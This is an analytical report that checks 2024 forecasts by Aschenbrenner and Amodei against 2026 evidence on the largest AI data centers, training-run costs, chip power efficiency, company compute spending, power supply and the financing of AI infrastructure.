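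The shortfall in computing capacity is not certain. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that would bring it to 10 million by mid-2028. The known projects imply a sharp slowdown, but some of the largest sites of 2028 may not be known yet. The land for Colossus 2 had not been cleared two years before it became the largest site in the world. But a late starter would now face long waits for equipment. Quartz reports an average wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers, so one ordered in December 2026 would arrive around May 2029.

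### What the 2030 row would require

The single cluster described in the row would cost a trillion dollars, which would buy 20 to 26 gigawatts of IT power at the two prices. That is more than the 15.7 gigawatts that all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have today. The cluster would also cost twice as much as the entire $500 billion Stargate program.

If chips become 1.34 times as power-efficient each year after 2028, the rate that Pilz and colleagues measured, the row's 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 19 gigawatts of IT power in 2030, rather than the row's 100 gigawatts. They would cost $730 billion to $940 billion, so the forecasts for cost and computing capacity are roughly consistent.

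Reaching them would take about a tenfold increase over Fairwater Wisconsin's planned size in a little over two years. If the power of the largest site kept doubling about once a year, a trillion-dollar site would arrive around 2031, but no company has announced one. The Ohio campus would have to be three to four times as large as planned and finished two years sooner.

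## Did a single model cost $10 billion to train?

Almost certainly no single model had cost $10 billion to train by early December 2026. The largest training run with a public estimate probably cost $1 billion or less, though nobody outside the companies has a good figure for the biggest models of 2026. In 2024, Amodei said models then in training cost about $1 billion. He forecast a few billion for 2025 and, at different times, $5 billion to $10 billion or more for 2026. His company has probably spent over $10 billion on research computing in 2026, so the answer depends on what counts as the cost of a model.

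### Three ways to count

The narrowest measure of a model's cost includes only the final training run, which directly produces the released model. Before that run, developers test ideas on a small scale, generate synthetic data, restart failed runs and train models they never release. A model's development cost includes the final run and the part of this earlier work that went into that model. The widest measure is everything a company spends on research computing in a year, including basic research and work on later models.

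Epoch AI estimated that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric means of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. If the three uncertainties are independent, the cost was probably between $200 million and $750 million.

Even that figure may be too high. The chip count is based on Microsoft's site at Goodyear, Arizona, and Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of how many chips the site had at the end of 2024 to 29,000 H100-equivalents. With that many, the run would have cost about $180 million, unless OpenAI also used chips elsewhere.

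OpenAI's research computing cost about $5 billion in 2024, out of nearly $7 billion for all computing. Journalists took the underlying figures from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, when the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion to $2 billion. With three years, that cost would be $3 billion, and research computing, including training, would come to $6 billion.

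| What one counts | Cost for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Final run | about $0.4 billion |
| Development cost | unknown, perhaps up to $4 billion |
| OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | about $5 billion |

The $4 billion comes from dividing the $5 billion among OpenAI's released models in proportion to the cost of their final training runs, which totaled about $480 million. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the research was for later models.

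*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had to publish their spending when they listed on the stock market. Final runs took 12.3 percent of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax may have needed fewer experiments because it could copy what had worked for the leading companies. Neither company is a good proxy for OpenAI, since they spent only $216 million and $141 million on research computing.

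Deciding what counts as a single model is also getting harder. OpenAI built reasoning models such as o1 by training an existing model further, and Epoch AI assumed that this took between 1 and 30 percent as much computation as training the original. The final run for such a model looks very cheap if one leaves out the cost of training the original.

### The largest runs of 2024 and 2025

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. Denain and Wu's formula converts operations into dollars:

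cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. For the Chinese companies in their analysis, Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. If Grok 4 was trained on H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, those assumptions imply a training cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion.

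The lower half of that range is more likely. Denain and Wu chose a low utilization because the Chinese companies' H800 chips have slower connections than H100s. At 35 percent utilization, Grok 4 would have needed about 400 million chip-hours, or all 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 for 12 weeks, costing $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. xAI owned those chips, and based on Epoch AI's estimate of a typical site's annual cost, 12 weeks of Colossus 1 comes to about $540 million. Reinforcement learning would raise the cost because chips run at much lower utilization while a model generates practice answers.

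OpenAI did not train a more expensive model that summer. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next.

These estimates fit Amodei's figure for 2024 better than his forecast for 2025. In November 2024 he allowed a factor of three either side of $1 billion, and GPT-4.5, estimated at about $390 million, falls just within that range. His April figure of about $1 billion for models in training is roughly 2.6 times the estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. Unless he was including experiments, he probably did not mean one of Anthropic's own models, because a $1 billion run would have taken 40 percent of the company's cloud computing spending that year. For 2025 he expected "a few billion", but Grok 4 probably cost less than half of that.

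### What the companies spent

Company accounts show the most that any model could have cost. The table gives computing expenses, which are mostly rent, so they already cover the cloud provider's chips, buildings and profit.

| Company | Period | All computing | Research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $5 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $16.3 billion | not public |
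| OpenAI | 2026 (plan) | $50 billion | not public |
| Anthropic | 2023 | $0.4 billion | not public |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $2.5 billion | not public |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion | more than half |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion | not public |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's president gave the $50 billion figure in court testimony, according to Epoch AI. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and Epoch AI takes that figure to cover all research computing. The other $2.7 billion is inferred from Anthropic's revenue of $4.5 billion and its reported gross margin of 40 percent.

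The best evidence for 2026 is the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26. It shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the computing went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If all the computing not used to serve customers went to research and development, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on computing for that purpose in six months.

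The split between training and serving customers can only be estimated, because the same chips can do both. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. Anthropic's compute spending then grew quickly, and Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter.

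OpenAI's accounts are less useful here because the headline figures do not separate training from other uses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter, cites a leaked audited statement for 2025 with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Almost half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, which is close to the $16.3 billion in the table. For xAI, SpaceX's stock-market filing describes the chips at Colossus 2, but there is no known public figure for what the company spends on training Grok.

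Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data center power at the end of the year. OpenAI may have overestimated its rival, or Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic also uses many Amazon and Google chips, which are probably cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, so the same training run could cost the two companies different amounts.

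### Could a 2026 model have cost $10 billion?

There is no good public estimate of what the final training run of any leading 2026 model cost, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have spent $10 billion on one, given its budget. Its computing expenses for the first nine months came to about $19 billion. If a third of that went to serving customers throughout the period, about $13 billion was left for research, and one $10 billion run would have used over three-quarters of it. At the shares Denain and Wu found, all of Anthropic's final runs for released models would together have cost $1.2 billion to $2.9 billion.

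OpenAI could spend more. If half of its planned $50 billion goes to research, the same shares give $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion for all final training runs. A single $5 billion model is conceivable on that budget, but it would leave very little for OpenAI's other releases. The shares exclude unreleased models, so they cannot rule out a very expensive one.

The size of the sites limits how much any training run could have cost, including runs for unreleased models. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion to $13 billion a year, and the higher figure is close to the price per gigawatt in OpenAI's contract with Oracle. New Carlisle had more total capacity over 2026 than any other site, and its full computing capacity from the start of the year to early December was worth $6.8 billion to $10.3 billion. Even at the higher estimate, Anthropic would have had to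 use practically the whole site all year for a single run to reach $10 billion. No other site had enough capacity for long enough to come as close.

A developer could have linked several sites, as Microsoft's Fairwater network allows, but the two Fairwater sites reached their present combined size only in mid-June. All the computing they could have done since then was worth roughly $4 billion to $6 billion.

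A more realistic case is a three-month run on all of Colossus 2 at its present size, which would cost $2.6 billion to $4.1 billion. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from GPT-4.5's $390 million in the summer of 2024 to about $3.5 billion at the end of 2026. Overall, the evidence favors a range of $1 billion to $4 billion for the most expensive final run of 2026.

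These figures also explain how the forecasts for clusters could come true while the forecasts for models did not. A three-month training run on Colossus 2, a $47 billion site, would cost only a twelfth to an eighteenth as much as the site. At those ratios, a $10 billion run of the same length would need a cluster costing roughly $120 billion to $180 billion, and nobody has built one. GPT-4's run cost about a fifth as much as its cluster, and at that ratio a run on Colossus 2 would cost about $9 billion. But GPT-4's run was unusually expensive relative to its cluster. At $100 million for three months, OpenAI would have paid the full price of the $500 million cluster in 15 months.

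### Why Amodei bought cautiously

Amodei explained his own purchases in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on February 13, 2026. He thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses" could arrive within one to two years, but he was much less sure how soon they would bring in trillions of dollars. He said that might take another year or two, or conceivably five.

A company has to reserve a data center one to two years before using it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) describes the risk this creates. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at around $10 billion. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion, and in theory the company could commit to spending a similar amount on computing. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. Even with $800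 billion of revenue, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

He accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers as a result, and accused unnamed rivals of not understanding the risks they were taking. He also said Anthropic was buying about as much as the biggest companies. His caution was about spending $1 trillion a year, a hundred times the cost of the model he had forecast for 2026, so it does not mean he had given up on that forecast. The lead times matter more, because Anthropic had to reserve much of its 2026 computing around the start of 2025, when its annualized revenue was only about $1 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Bye, 2026).

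Revenue has since grown faster than the tenfold path. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $67 billion at an annual rate. Tenfold annual growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have given about $38 billion by the middle of that quarter. But third-quarter revenue was only 45 percent above the second quarter's. That is a pace of 4.4 times a year, below the fivefold growth in Amodei's example of ruin.

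By October, Anthropic had committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Forlini also lists $125.2 billion of rent for data centers that Anthropic will run more directly and up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX. These would account for the difference if her main figure excludes them. Some of the contracts last 20 years and others start in 2028 or later, so even $800 billion would amount to far less than the $1 trillion a year that Amodei had refused to buy.

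### Scoring the model forecasts

| Amodei's forecast | Most expensive final run | Research computing at one company |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: about $1 billion | about $0.4 billion (GPT-4.5) | about $5 billion (OpenAI) |
| 2025: a few billion | $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion (Grok 4) | $4.1 billion (Anthropic) |
| 2026: $5 billion to $10 billion or more | probably $1 billion to $4 billion | about $13 billion in nine months (Anthropic) |

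Amodei's April 2024 forecast was clearly about training runs, so it is fairest to judge it by the cost of the final run. By that measure, he was roughly right about 2024, too high for 2025 and probably too high for 2026. Almost certainly no final run cost $10 billion, a figure he had hedged, and a $5 billion run is unlikely but possible.

Counting all research computing would make the 2026 forecast correct, but it would make his figure for 2024 five times too low. Development cost might fit best, but outsiders cannot measure it without knowing which experiments belonged to which model. Google and Meta do not separate the computing for their leading models from the rest of their spending, so his figures cannot be checked against either company's models, even roughly.

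Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute. If the figures separated final training runs from experiments, they would considerably narrow the cost estimates for those runs.

Amodei's looser forecast from June 2024 included a model costing $10 billion by 2027, which could still happen. A site with 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, the size Musk has promised for Colossus 2, could do $10 billion worth of computing in about four to six months.

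## Why compute, power and cost departed from the predicted path

Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster's computing capacity and power to grow at the same rate, by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Only computing capacity has kept to that path. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record computing capacity at a single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. In September, it estimated that the record for IT power had grown by a factor of only 2.3 a year.

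Both trends rest on few sites, with ten record-setting data points for computing and six for power. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates within their margins of error, growth in computing ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year and growth in power from 1.5 to 2.9 times. These ranges overlap, so the trends alone are weak evidence that the two diverged, and the chips themselves are better evidence.

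### Why power grew more slowly

Colossus 1 needed 1.39 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent in September 2024, and Colossus 2 needed 0.84 in November 2026. The comparison is fairly clean because both sites use Nvidia chips and their owner has disclosed most of the chip counts. Colossus 2 had almost 15 times the computing capacity of Colossus 1 but needed only nine times the power, because its newer chips did about 1.65 times as much computing per watt, an improvement of 25 percent a year.

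Epoch AI's two trends imply that energy efficiency improved faster, by about 43 percent a year, partly because both records began with Google's Papillion site. The older chips there needed almost 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent on the estimates used for the trends, or 2.35 kilowatts on Epoch AI's later, higher estimate of the site's computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues' estimate of 34 percent a year falls between this rate and the slower one.

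The table uses Epoch AI's capacity estimates and its standard price. The figures for Lake Mariner, where Anthropic uses Google's TPU v7 chips, come from Epoch AI's list of updates.

| Site | Date | IT power per H100-equivalent | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 1.39 kW | $53,000 |
| New Carlisle | October 2026 | 1.27 kW | $48,000 |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 0.84 kW | $32,000 |
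| Abilene | November 2026 | 0.81 kW | $31,000 |
| Lake Mariner | October 2026 | 0.72 kW | $27,000 |
| Hyperion, first phase | January 2028 (projected) | 0.40 kW | $15,000 |
| Stargate New Mexico | December 2028 (projected) | 0.34 kW | $13,000 |

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumed a constant 1 kilowatt of facility power per H100-equivalent because he thought that once chip designers had moved to the least precise arithmetic that still worked, efficiency would improve only as fast as manufacturing, which is slow. Colossus 1 needed about 1.95 kilowatts in 2024, including cooling, Colossus 2 needs 1.18, and Hyperion should need about 0.5 in 2028. His figure was therefore too low for 2024 and will be too high for 2028. His power forecast for 2026 came close partly because his low starting figure and his assumption of almost no progress nearly cancelled out by then.

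Growth in power may slow further. Epoch AI found that the three record-setting sites due in 2028 would each have about half the power the trend implies. When it fitted a line to past and planned records together, growth fell from 2.3 to 1.5 times a year after 2026. Epoch AI considers this at most weak evidence of a slowdown, because the later part of the line is based on only five projected records, whose sizes and dates are uncertain.

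### Did computing get cheaper as fast as he assumed?

Epoch AI prices Abilene at $31.2 billion for 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about $31,000 each. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4's cluster cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent in 2022. Compute per dollar therefore rose 12 to 13 percent a year, but it would have to rise 22 percent a year for his 2030 cluster to cost $1 trillion. At the slower rate, that cluster would cost about $2 trillion.

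Epoch AI derives its cost estimates from power, so halving the power a chip uses per unit of computing also halves the estimated cost per unit.

Other estimates of Abilene's cost imply even less progress. Van Nieuwerburgh's price works out to about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, an improvement of 5 to 6 percent a year. If the $55 billion implied by press reports is right, the cost was $54,000 per H100-equivalent, and computing has not become cheaper since 2022.

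The result also depends heavily on how one converts GPT-4's A100 chips, which lack an 8-bit mode, into H100-equivalents. The table compares three conversions, each with Epoch AI's cost for Abilene. The second conversion assumes that the newest chips outperform the H100 by the same factor in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit.

| Conversion | H100-equivalents in GPT-4's cluster | Cost of each | Yearly improvement by 2026 |
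|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's estimate | 10,000 | $50,000 | 12% |
| 16-bit speed for every chip | 7,600 | $66,000 | 20% |
| 16-bit speed for the A100, 8-bit for newer chips | 3,800 | $132,000 | 41% |

The third conversion counts the switch to less precise arithmetic as a price cut. That is reasonable for a developer who can train an equally good model in 8-bit arithmetic, but it mixes progress in training methods with the price of hardware. The second is the fairest measure of hardware improvement, which it puts just below the 22 percent Aschenbrenner needed, provided Epoch AI's cost is right. The first is the right one for scoring his table because he used it to build the table.

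Even a consistent count of H100-equivalents leaves out some differences between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A new chip can therefore be more useful for serving users than you would expect from its H100-equivalent count. For training, Patel and Nishball (2025), who ran tests on more than 2,000 H100s, cautioned that comparing them with the newer Blackwell chips is less simple than Nvidia makes it look.

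### Chip and memory prices

Chip prices rose almost as fast as chip performance. xAI reportedly paid at least $60,000 each for the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. Each has the rated performance of about 2.5 H100s, so the price per H100-equivalent was about $24,000, only slightly less than the $25,000 that Aschenbrenner used for the H100 itself.

He had already noted that the H100 was about twice as fast as the A100 but cost about twice as much, and he warned that shortages could make chips more expensive. He also cited data that showed computing per dollar had improved less than tenfold in a decade, or under 26 percent a year, and he expected progress to slow if anything. His assumption of 35 percent a year was therefore optimistic by his own evidence.

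Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged next to the processor, rose from 52 percent of component costs for AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Spending on all components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of the rise may reflect more memory per chip rather than higher prices.

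Memory is still only a small part of what buyers pay. Dean estimated that the four largest spenders alone paid $183 billion for AI servers in 2025, and the $52 billion is less than a third of that. The rest covers other server parts, assembly and sellers' profits. Doubling the price of high-bandwidth memory would have raised the cost of those servers by less than a fifth, unless sellers had also raised their margins.

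The next generation of chips could bring costs back to the predicted path. At $13,000 to $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the sites due in 2028 would bring the improvement since 2022 to about 24 percent a year, slightly better than Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster requires. But those estimates assume Nvidia's new Rubin chips will cost no more per watt than the current ones, and nobody outside the companies knows the prices buyers have agreed for 2028.

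### Power and the turn to gas

Many people predicted that electricity would limit the largest clusters. SemiAnalysis wrote in early 2024 that the AI boom would need large numbers of transformers and generators, several months before Aschenbrenner wrote that power was probably the biggest constraint on supply. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, Dubach (2026) credits him with identifying power as the main constraint but adds that careful readers of SemiAnalysis could have reached many of the same conclusions.

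Developers have largely adopted his answer, natural gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts plans for 177 gigawatts of gas generation dedicated to data centers. In a case study of Anthropic, it estimates that on-site gas plants will supply about a quarter of the power for the company's contracted US sites. About 80 percent of that on-site capacity will use engines or simple-cycle turbines, which burn more fuel per unit of electricity than combined-cycle plants because they do not reuse their exhaust heat. Developers probably accept the lower efficiency because these simpler machines are quicker to install.

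Aschenbrenner underestimated how long gas plants would take to build and how much they would cost. He thought combined-cycle plants could be built in about two years, but Dubach reports that lead times for the largest turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold all their production through 2027. Aschenbrenner budgeted about $1 billion per gigawatt for complete gas plants, while Anthropic recently secured 1.7 gigawatts of heavy-duty generators for $3.4 billion, or $2 billion per gigawatt. That is only about 5 percent of the cost of a gigawatt site, so the delay is a much bigger problem than the price.

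It is hard to say how much delay power caused, because companies rarely explain why a building is late. Power at least partly caused the longest delay among the 2026 sites, about 13 months at Prometheus, where some halls depend on new gas plants. It also helped end OpenAI's plan to expand at Abilene, where electricity for the new buildings was at least a year away.

### Chips, packaging and memory

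SemiAnalysis, Aschenbrenner and Goldman Sachs' analysts warned in 2024 about shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. They were right about the global chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor wafers. Aschenbrenner's figures for AI's share of wafers, 5 to 10 percent in 2024 and about 25 percent in 2026, imply roughly 14 percent for 2025.

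Packaging was the first of these bottlenecks, and Epoch AI dates it to late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000. The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than the sixfold growth of 2023 but faster than the roughly 2.2-fold growth that Dean's forecast implied.

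There is no clear evidence that a chip shortage delayed the largest sites. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than Colossus 2 contains. A buyer near the front of the queue could fill one very large site, but there were not enough chips for every developer to do so. Aschenbrenner was therefore right to rank power above chips as a limit on the largest cluster, although packaging and memory limited the total number of AI chips.

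A chip delay could matter more for the sites due in 2028, several of which are expected to use Rubin chips. Nvidia had started shipping them by October 2026, but Epoch AI noted that the company recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter ending in July.

### Construction times

Aschenbrenner expected buyers to wait about a year for chips and much longer for land, permits, power and buildings. Epoch AI (2025) reported that a gigawatt site could be built in two years or less. Colossus 2 was built that quickly, while New Carlisle and Abilene took slightly longer. All three reached a gigawatt of facility power within about four months of their forecast dates, though Abilene's last two buildings are unconfirmed.

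Even these short delays matter because the cluster size in Aschenbrenner's forecast grows by about a fifth every two months. A cluster that opens two months late is therefore 18 percent smaller than the forecast for its opening day, and one that opens four months late is 32 percent smaller.

Construction time is a greater obstacle. On his predicted path, clusters grow tenfold every two years, so a site that takes two years to build must be designed to be ten times the size of the largest one operating when work begins. To have a 10-gigawatt cluster in August 2028, a company would have had to start building it around August 2026. No known site under construction is close to that size.

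### Local opposition

The main 2024 forecasts gave little attention to opposition from residents. Aschenbrenner worried about permits and regulation mostly because the procedures were slow. Opposition has since become a serious risk for new projects. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that protests and lawsuits have delayed the start of Stratos, a 9-gigawatt project in Utah that would use more electricity than the rest of the state. The article does not give the length of the delay, and it notes that many other large sites are on schedule.

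A temporary ban on new data centers mainly threatens projects that have not begun. There is no sign that such a ban delayed any of the five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach a gigawatt in 2026. Opposition could have more effect on Colossus 3 and the full Hyperion campus, which still need approvals.

Developers have kept proposing sites anyway. Uptime Institute, a company that researches and certifies data centers, counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026 (*Giant data centers 1H26*, 2026). Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects only half of such proposals to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, and concludes that developers will use 25 percent of the power they have planned. Taken literally, this calculation leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their plans, so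 the true share could be higher.

### More investment than forecast

Total spending ran ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle alone will have capital expenditure of more than $800 billion.

Aschenbrenner's total covers AI chips, data centers and power supplies worldwide. The $800 billion covers all capital spending by the five companies, including ordinary cloud servers and Amazon's warehouses, but excludes SpaceX, smaller cloud companies and Chinese developers. In 2020, before the AI boom, the five spent about $97 billion. Even if twice that amount went to things other than AI in 2026, their AI spending would still be about $600 billion.

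Other estimates for 2026 are lower, partly because they are older. The BloombergNEF estimate reflects analysts' expectations in February, and Quartz (2026) published its figures in May.

| Estimate | Companies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | 14 largest listed data center operators | just under $450 billion | nearly $750 billion |
| Quartz | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $413 billion | $600 billion to $700 billion |
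| Van Nieuwerburgh | those four and Oracle | more than $400 billion | more than $800 billion |

Epoch AI puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, the level Aschenbrenner expected in 2027. Investment is between three months and a year ahead of his forecast, depending on how much of the spending one attributes to AI.

Companies invested more than he expected but had less revenue, and they borrowed to cover part of the gap between the two. He extrapolated that a big technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $47 billion in May, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February.

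### Will lenders keep paying?

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. They can cover some of the gap from savings, but they are also turning to leases, joint ventures and private loans. In many of these deals a separate company borrows the money and owns the data center, and the technology company pays rent, as Meta does at Hyperion.

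Aschenbrenner expected a corporate bond sale of several hundred billion dollars after one company's AI revenue reached $100 billion. Instead, lenders have committed tens of billions of dollars at a time to companies with far less revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing for a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion.

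The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years, and puts Anthropic's payments toward repaying the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and it must cover most remaining losses on two of the three parts of the loan.

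| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more for part B than for A2. Part B's lenders are repaid last, which explains some of the difference, so the guarantee is worth less than 2.75 points.

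Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for 1.43 gigawatts of data centers at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centers and supply their capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. If the TPU systems fill those buildings, the two sets of loans total about $35 billion per gigawatt of IT power, more than 90 percent of Epoch AI's standard price for a complete site.

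Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The timing supports this, since investors arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped. But the deal is weaker evidence that investors trust Anthropic itself, because Broadcom guarantees all but 13 percent of the equipment loan. Broadcom and its lenders want to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. Guarantees on the same scale would total $400 billion to $600 billion, although each one shrinks as the borrower repays.

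An article in The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, and a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Together, these figures imply an investment of over $7 trillion. The article introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies with smaller balance sheets than Google or Microsoft, so part of the disagreement is about which companies need the money.

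Van Nieuwerburgh worries about what happens if demand disappoints. Borrowers are taking on long-term debt for equipment that ages quickly and has few possible tenants, and the separate companies make it hard to see who would bear the losses. He projects that American AI construction will average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the country's railroad or telecommunications booms. Aschenbrenner's precedent, British railway investment in the 1840s, was larger, totaling about 40 percent of one year's GDP, or 4 percent a year.

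So far, difficulty raising money has affected who builds a site more than whether it gets built. When lenders became uneasy about Oracle's plans at Abilene, Microsoft took over the expansion. Such takeovers depend on someone with strong credit wanting the capacity.

### Why so little of the money went into one site

Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's price, equal to about 6 percent of the five companies' capital expenditure for 2026. SpaceX, which owns the site, is not one of the five. A tenth of the five companies' spending would have paid for a site 1.7 times as large.

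One reason nobody built the predicted giant cluster is that companies need many of their chips to serve users. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand. A developer can send separate user requests to any site with available chips, so several smaller data centers work about as well as one giant cluster and can draw on different power grids.

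By the end of 2025, developers had spread their computing across many sites. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's power figures that the company then had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total. Abilene had 255,000, or 15 percent. Across the industry, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database average about 160 megawatts of IT power, and Colossus 2 has only 8 percent of their total.

Competition divides the money further, since each large company builds for itself or its own customers. Even Microsoft put its linked Fairwater sites in two states.

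The largest site's share of the world's computing capacity will probably shrink over the next two years. The capacity of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, while projects now under construction would increase the largest site's capacity only about 1.8-fold a year through 2028.
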